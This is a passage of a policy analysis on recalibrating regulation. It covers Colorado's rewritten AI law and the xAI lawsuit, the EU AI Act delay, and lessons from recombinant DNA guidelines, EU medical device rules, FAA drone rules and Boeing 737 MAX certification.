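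A task force of officials, companies and consumer advocates reported in early 2025 that its members still disagreed on central points, and a bill to amend the law failed that spring. In August 2025 Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session called mainly to close a budget gap. Legislators again failed to agree on the content, so they changed only the start date, to 30 June 2026. As in the EU, the delay gave everyone more time without settling whether the duties were too strict. Colorado delayed its law because legislators disagreed, though, not because standards were missing.

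Colorado legislators had only thin estimates of the law's effects. Legislative staff attach a fiscal note to each bill, but the note covers mainly what the bill will cost the government. The Common Sense Institute, a free-market research group in the state, forecast job losses, but its forecast depended on assumptions about how companies would react to a law that had never applied. Research elsewhere had found biased hiring and lending tools, but nobody had counted how many people in Colorado such tools affected, or how many of those cases the law would have prevented.

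### The federal order and xAI's lawsuit

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of the most burdensome ones by 11 March 2026. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had such laws. The order criticised Colorado's law by name, on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

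An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court can block one. xAI asked a federal court to strike down the Colorado law, arguing among other things that it violated free speech, and the Justice Department joined the case in support of xAI. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment, partly because its definition of discrimination exempted tools that companies use to increase diversity. In April 2026 the court issued a stay, pausing the dispute before any judge had ruled on the merits.

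Even a ruling for xAI would have been little evidence that the law was too strict or too lax, because whether a law is constitutional doesn't determine whether it prevents enough harm to justify its costs. But the lawsuit meant that legislators had to choose between defending the 2024 law in court against the federal government, with its start date two months away, and replacing it.

Polis had meanwhile convened a working group to draft a new approach. On 14 May 2026, SB 26-189 replaced the old law, effective January 2027.

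### What Colorado dropped and kept

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Assess the system's impact | Yes | No |
| Notify people about the system | Yes | Yes |
| Explain decisions that go against them | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | Yes | Yes |

Colorado dropped the duties that required companies to look for problems in advance and kept those that help individuals after a decision. A biased hiring tool can still be illegal under ordinary discrimination law, but Colorado's AI law no longer requires companies to look for the bias.

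The new law should produce some evidence that New York City's hiring law has not. If rejected applicants know that a system assessed them, they can complain, and the number of complaints will be more informative than it is in New York. Human review could be even more useful. Suppose a tool rejects 10,000 people, 200 ask for a review, and reviewers overturn 40 decisions. The 20% success rate overstates the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask. The 40 reversals show only that at least 0.4% of all rejections were wrong. If a company also reviewed 200 rejections chosen at random, it would have a fair estimate of the tool's error rate.

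Individual reviews are a poor way to find discrimination, however. A woman who receives an honest explanation of her rejection cannot tell from it whether the tool rejects women more often than men. Finding that out requires comparing the two groups. The impact assessments were the natural place to do this, and the attorney general could have asked to see them. Colorado may have lost little by abolishing the assessments if companies would have filled them with boilerplate, as New York's audits suggest some would have. But the state could have checked by collecting the first year's assessments before deciding.

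### Whether to wait for evidence

The best argument for rewriting a law early is that it keeps companies from spending money on duties that are about to disappear. A Colorado employer that hired consultants in the spring of 2026 for its first impact assessment would have wasted the fee. Legislators who have already decided to change a duty gain nothing by making companies meet it for a few months first. An early change is also easier to make, because once companies have paid to comply, they have a reason to defend the rule against competitors that haven't.

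Frequent rewrites also give companies a reason to put off compliance. Suppose a company can prepare for a duty now for €200,000, or in a rush just before the deadline for €300,000. If legislators scrap the duty in the meantime, a company that waited pays nothing. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if the company thinks the chance of repeal is more than one in three. Each rewrite makes repeal look more likely, so more companies reach the next deadline unprepared, which becomes an argument for another delay. BEUC complained that the EU's amendment, which gave slower companies 16 more months, undermined the efforts of responsible businesses that had already begun to comply.

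The politicians who steered the amendment through Parliament described it differently. The European Parliament quoted the conservative Arba Kokalari as telling entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The liberal Michael McNamara said that it created legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure. Both descriptions are accurate. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported in July that industry found the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

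Their disagreement will be hard to resolve because postponing the rules also postponed the evidence. If the EU's rules for listed uses had applied from August 2026, companies would now have four months of actual costs to report. If Colorado's first law had started on 30 June 2026, legislators returning in January 2027 would have had six months of experience with it. They will have almost no experience with the new law until their 2028 session.

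The EU would have lost less evidence if it had adopted the grace period some businesses proposed, in which the rules applied but authorities imposed no fines. Careful companies would have begun to comply, and officials could have asked them what it cost and which requirements they could not meet without standards. Many other companies would have ignored the rules, and companies in countries without an authority would have had nowhere to send incident reports. Even so, the Commission would have replaced part of its 2021 cost forecast with actual costs well before 2028.

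Colorado's requirements for notices, explanations and human reviews are due to start in January 2027, 11 months before the EU's rules for hiring tools. Many software companies sell to employers in both places. If someone in Colorado collects the figures from the first day, European officials could learn how many people ask for a review, how often reviewers change the decision and what each review costs.

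## Whether recalibration worked for earlier technologies

The rewritten AI laws in Europe and Colorado haven't produced results yet, but rules for older technologies have. American officials loosened their rules on genetic engineering within a few years and their rules on drones over about a decade. The EU tightened its rules on medical devices and is now loosening them. The US let aircraft makers check more and more of their own work, until two crashes killed 346 people and Congress reversed course.

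### Genetic engineering: rules for a danger nobody had seen

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. They usually used the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some scientists feared that it might pick up a dangerous gene in the laboratory, escape and spread among people, though nobody had seen this happen. In 1974, leading researchers called for a pause on certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on how to proceed.

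In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned their conclusions into guidelines that ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the lab, and a few experiments were prohibited. According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, the guidelines were at first binding only on NIH-funded research. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

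Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not heard enough from experts on infection, who thought it improbable that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could turn into an epidemic germ. Yet the first revision took effect only in January 1979, 30 months after the original. The NIH had promised frequent updates without setting a procedure for making them, so opponents could attack each step as improper. It also had to write an environmental impact statement, a document designed for projects such as dams and highways. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, none of which passed.

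Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, planned to test the danger by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and seeing whether the bacteria could infect mice. Opponents sued in May 1977 to block the study, but a judge refused to stop it in March 1978. The results came out a year later. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. One form of the purified DNA, with two copies of the virus's genome joined end to end, did infect mice when injected, though much less readily than the virus itself.

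The mouse study tested the mechanism that people were afraid of, so officials could learn more from a few hundred mice than from years without an accident. By 1978 American researchers had completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA. Even if none of them had made anyone ill, by the rule of three the risk could still have been as high as 1.2% per investigation, which is far too high for something that might start an epidemic.

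The 1979 revision also set up a procedure for later changes. The NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director then decided. The committee gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists. The rules then changed about every ten months:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Many experiments exempt, lower containment for others |
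| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work with K-12, and often notice to a local committee instead of the NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more host organisms |
| July 1981 | Most work with K-12 exempt |
| April 1982 | Further simplification, but the guidelines stay compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

About 80% of studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption covered most of the research. David Baltimore, who had helped organize the Asilomar conference, and Allan Campbell wanted to go further, and proposed in 1981 that the guidelines become a voluntary code. Johnson reports that the committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that kept them compulsory.

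Critics of this loosening pointed out in late 1979 that weakened bacteria had survived in people for longer than expected, and had also survived in sewage and on laboratory benches. Nobody had tested whether the bacteria could pass their new genes to the species that make up most of the human gut flora. The critics also saw the mouse results as a warning, because some of the DNA had been infectious. They complained that every exemption increased the pressure for the next one. Committee members approved a project to clone parts of the foot-and-mouth virus, and learned only after the vote that there had been an outbreak the year before near the laboratory supplying it.

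The objections about survival were sound, since the weakened bacteria were one of the two safeguards. But bacteria can survive without causing disease, and the NIH went ahead in January 1980. No outbreak followed. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, estimates that the episode delayed research by at most two or three years. He thinks the main fault of the 1976 rules was the lack of a clear process for revising them, more than their initial caution. Walters sat on the committee for three terms and does not explain how he reached his estimate. It also leaves out any patients who got new treatments later than they might have.

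### Medical devices: stricter rules and too few people to apply them

The EU has never had a single agency that approves medical devices. Under laws from the 1990s, the maker of a riskier device had to obtain a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national government authorizes to do the checks. In March 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system.

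The scandal led to the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which required more clinical evidence, stricter supervision of notified bodies, and recertification of products already on sale. The regulation only partly addressed the problem at PIP, which was fraud. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the industrial silicone. More clinical evidence on the approved implant would not have exposed that, but unannounced visits might have, and the Commission had already told notified bodies to make them in 2013. The better argument for more clinical evidence came from another scandal of the same period, over metal hip joints that had reached the market with very little testing in people and shed particles into patients' bodies.

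The new rules applied from May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, and most old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Notified bodies could not issue new certificates fast enough. The Commission reported that by October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, while almost 23,000 old certificates were still valid. At that pace, they expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline. One new certificate may replace several old ones, so the gap was smaller than the difference between these totals, but still large.

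This backlog was good evidence because the notified bodies counted their own files. But like the missing AI standards, it was evidence about capacity and did not show that the rules were too strict.

Industry also produced surveys of products that companies were withdrawing. In 2022 the trade association MedTech Europe reported that more than half of the manufacturers that answered planned to cut their range. The surveys have several weaknesses:

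- **They asked about plans.** Companies answered while they were lobbying for more time, and some of them may have changed their plans once they got it.
- **They did not weigh products by use.** A company that drops 40 outdated versions of a screw counts the same as one that drops the only catheter for a rare operation.
- **They had no baseline.** Companies also retire products when the rules stay the same.

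Ignoring the normal rate of withdrawal can change the result a great deal. Suppose companies normally retire 5% of their products each year. Over three years they would drop about 14% anyway, so if a survey finds that they plan to drop 20% in that time, the rule accounts for only about six percentage points. Economists studying apps after the GDPR could at least count products that had actually disappeared. Nobody could do that for devices, because the EU's public database was years late and registration became compulsory only in May 2026.

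Doctors supplied more convincing evidence. Heart specialists who treat newborns reported trouble getting the balloon catheters they use to widen an opening inside the heart. They could name the product, the operation and the lack of a substitute, so officials could check the claim. Since January 2025, manufacturers that expect to stop supplying a device have had to warn authorities, normally six months ahead, if stopping could cause serious harm. These warnings should be far better evidence than the surveys, because they concern particular devices and the law requires them.

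The EU responded quickly to the backlog, with the Commission proposing an extension in January 2023 that became law in March. Riskier devices got until December 2027 and the rest until December 2028, but only if the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed a contract with a notified body by September 2024. The EU attached no such conditions when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

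Revising the substance has taken much longer. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* traces the reform to an evaluation that the Commission launched in 2024, ahead of the May 2027 deadline in the 2017 law's review clause. The European Parliament's research department reports that the evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Members' Research Service, 2026). The law firm A&O Shearman adds in *Medical devices* that repeated extensions had not solved the remaining problems. The Commission published a 170-page proposal on 16 December 2025.

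The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 and, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, largely kept the Commission's text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote later that month. The member states agreed on their own position on 8 December and still have to negotiate with Parliament.

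The reform would also change how the AI Act covers medical devices. The Commission wants AI in devices to follow mainly the device rules, with AI requirements added there if necessary. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members, including TÜV Rheinland, earn money from those checks, but its alternative deserves attention. *Medizinprodukte*, its statement on the member states' position, proposes lighter checks and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone. EU payment law already treats providers this way, based on their fraud rates. A device maker has far fewer failures to count than a bank has frauds, so its record would be a weaker guide to the safety of its next product.

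It is still unclear whether the 2017 rules made patients safer. Devices with old certificates can stay on sale until 2027 or 2028, so the stricter approval rules have never applied to the whole market. Legislators are about to loosen the rules with plenty of evidence about their costs but little about the harm they prevented.

### Drones: learning from exemptions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) originally treated a small commercial drone much like any other aircraft. An estate agent who wanted aerial photographs of a house needed special permission. In 2012 Congress allowed exemptions for drones that posed little risk, and in September 2014 the FAA granted the first ones to a group of film companies. It had granted more than 5,000 by the time a general rule replaced them in August 2016.

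When an agency grants the same exemption thousands of times on nearly the same conditions, as happened here, the general rule no longer fits the cases it covers, and the agency has already drafted most of the replacement. Under the 2016 rule, known as Part 107, anyone who passed a test could fly a drone of less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) for business. Flights had to be in daylight, normally below 400 feet, within the pilot's sight and away from people not involved in them. A pilot who wanted to break one of these limits could ask for a waiver by explaining how the flight would still be safe.

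Most of the early drone waivers were for flying at night. When the FAA proposed in February 2019 to allow night flights without a waiver, it had issued more than 1,000 of these waivers and knew of no accident under them. The final rule, which took effect in April 2021, requires extra training and lights that other pilots can see, similar to the conditions the FAA had been writing into the waivers. The same rule allowed some flights over people, with stricter conditions for drones that would cause worse injuries if they fell.

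The number of waivers does not show how many flights pilots made. If 1,000 pilots each made 30 night flights without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as one in 10,000 flights. That may be acceptable for a two-pound drone over an empty field, but probably not for a heavy one over a stadium. The pilots also chose to apply for waivers, just as companies choose to join a sandbox. The FAA's caution about flights over people therefore made sense, even though its record on night flights looked perfect.

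Flying beyond the pilot's sight has been harder to regulate. Deliveries and pipeline inspections need it, but the drone has to avoid other aircraft without a person watching. The FAA allowed these flights case by case for years and proposed a general rule in August 2025. A June 2025 presidential order had called for a final rule within 240 days, or by the start of February 2026. Instead of finishing by then, the FAA reopened comments on how drones and crewed aircraft should keep apart. Nearly ten years after Part 107, companies still needed individual approval for these flights.

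A drone hit an army helicopter near New York in 2017, and another damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles in January 2025. Both operators had flown their drones out of sight, which the rules already prohibited. These collisions are a reason for better enforcement, and the FAA now requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position. They are much weaker evidence about whether the limits themselves were right, though they show what can happen when people fly drones out of sight without equipment that makes up for not seeing them.

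### Aircraft certification: good figures and a bad rule

Before a new airliner carries passengers, the FAA has to certify that its design is safe. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it has long let some employees of manufacturers approve parts of the work on its behalf. In 2005 it created a system that let a company run a whole unit of these employees. Boeing had such a unit from 2009. Congress pushed for more delegation in 2012 and again in a law signed on 5 October 2018.

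The accident figures seemed to support this. From February 2009 to April 2018 no passenger died in an accident on a major US airline, and in 2017 nobody in the world died in a crash of a commercial passenger jet. This was the safest period in aviation history, so anyone checking the accident record would have seen no sign that delegation had gone too far.

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Both planes had a new flight control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

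During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful without telling everyone at the FAA who needed to know. Pilots' manuals did not describe the system. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had received only fragmented information about MCAS. FAA engineers had not seen the final design, so they had little chance of questioning it.

Accident counts could not have warned anyone in time. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017, and airlines had probably flown it around 250,000 times before the first crash. That many flights without a crash is compatible with a rate as high as 12 fatal crashes per million flights, while the normal rate for modern jets is well below one. Industry-wide accident rates were even less useful, because they came almost entirely from older designs that the FAA had certified years earlier under closer supervision.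 Weaker certification affects the accident rate only once the planes approved under it are flying.

Other evidence did point to a problem. Congressional investigators later found that in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general had criticized the FAA's oversight of these units in 2015. Judging whether delegation worked required knowing how the checks were going, and these two sources came close to showing that.

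A clear warning was not enough to make the FAA ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis. The US grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

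In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who do checks on its behalf, made it illegal for managers to pressure them, and required companies to disclose critical flight control systems. It is hard to say how much safer the law has made new designs, since few have gone through certification since. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had left out the bolts. That was a failure of production, which the FAA also lets manufacturers help check.

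The weakness in the American system may have been more in what Boeing had to tell the FAA, and in how well its checkers could resist pressure from their managers, than in how many checks the FAA delegated to the company. European regulators also rely heavily on manufacturers' own engineers, and the competing Airbus model had no similar disaster.

In 2019, the FAA took over the final sign-off of each new Boeing 737 MAX. It is now restoring some of Boeing's powers, and since September 2025 the two have signed off some planes in alternate weeks. Comparing the defects inspectors find in each group should help show, before anyone gets hurt, whether the FAA has loosened its oversight too much.

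### Comparing the four

The EU's device rules appear twice below because legislators have moved them in both directions.

| Regime | Signal | Delay | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Expert judgment on infection, then animal experiments | Two years for the first revision, then a change every ten months or so | Looser | No known outbreak, research perhaps two or three years behind |
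| Medical devices, from 2010 | Fraudulent breast implants and faulty hip joints | Seven years to the law, 11 until it applied | Stricter | Approval backlog, effect on safety unclear |
| Medical devices, from 2022 | Backlog and reports of withdrawn products | Five months to extend the deadlines, over four years and counting for the revision | Looser | Still under negotiation |
| Drones | Thousands of similar exemptions and waivers | Two years to the general rule, almost five more for night flights | Looser | Routine commercial flights, still with a line-of-sight limit in early 2026 |
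| Aircraft certification | Two crashes | 26 months from the first crash | Stricter | Too few new designs to judge |

Recalibration depends less on measurable harm than one might expect. Aviation has some of the best accident statistics of any industry, but they did not reveal the problem. The NIH recalibrated its genetic engineering rules well even though the feared harm never occurred, because experiments tested whether that harm was possible. Payment fraud thresholds work because fraud shows up within weeks. An accident rate that changes only years after officials weaken a check cannot guide them in the same way.

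Gradual steps helped the NIH and the FAA's drone office because each change affected a limited group of activities and left time to see the results. The EU instead put thousands of existing medical devices through new checks by the same date. But small steps are a safeguard only if officials can detect that the last one was a mistake. Delegation to aircraft makers also grew gradually, over more than a decade, and officials could not detect such mistakes from accident figures.

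The cases differ most clearly in who produced the evidence. The NIH paid for experiments on the risks it was regulating, and the drone rules gave the FAA a stream of applications in which pilots explained how they would fly safely. By contrast, the EU had no working register for counting devices when it needed one, and the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it what Boeing had changed. The EU and the FAA could each have arranged for better information at the start for a small fraction of the cost of the later repairs.

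Power to amend a rule without a new law also helps, but the cases support this less strongly than one might expect. The NIH director's power to change the guidelines made the steady revisions after 1979 possible, but he had the same power from 1976 to 1978 and could hardly use it because nobody had agreed on a procedure. The FAA could have taken work back from Boeing at any time. The EU needed a new law to extend its device deadlines, but it passed one in about ten weeks because hardly anyone opposed it. A power to amend seems most useful for routine changes that a legislature would not prioritize, such as those from the EPA's reviews of its air quality limits.

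Four chosen cases cannot prove a general rule. There are about as many possible explanations as cases, and all four cases are famous, so they probably went unusually well or unusually badly. Much of the account of genetic engineering comes from people who ran the system. Luck also played a part. If K-12 had turned out to be dangerous, historians would now call the same step-by-step relaxation reckless and say its 1979 critics were right.

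### Where AI is different

Walters notes that most of the money for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal, so scientists who broke the NIH's guidelines risked losing their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in California, tried an unauthorized gene treatment on two patients abroad, and the NIH reduced his funding. AI regulators lack this leverage because AI companies mostly pay for their own research. The companies can also afford to wait out a fine, so a regulator who wants evidence from them needs a legal right to it.

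The NIH's evidence also stayed relevant for longer than evidence about an AI model would. Four fifths of the experiments used the same strain of bacteria, K-12, so a 1979 study of it still applied in 1981. AI models change faster, so an exemption would have to depend on something that stays the same across versions, such as a type of use or a safeguard.

A drone that crashes at night does not make other drones crash, so trying a looser rule on a small group limits the damage to that group. Kolt and colleagues argue that failures can spread between AI systems. If they do, the same approach would not contain the damage, which would make it less safe for AI agents that act on the open internet than for a tool that sorts job applications inside one company.

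AI closely resembles the aircraft case in one respect. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems in the listed areas, including hiring, will assess their own products without a notified body. They will avoid the queue that device makers faced, but authorities will depend on what companies choose to record, and few incidents may come to light for years even if the assessments are poor. National authorities could start by redoing a random sample of these assessments in the first months of 2028, before they have any accident figures to reassure them.
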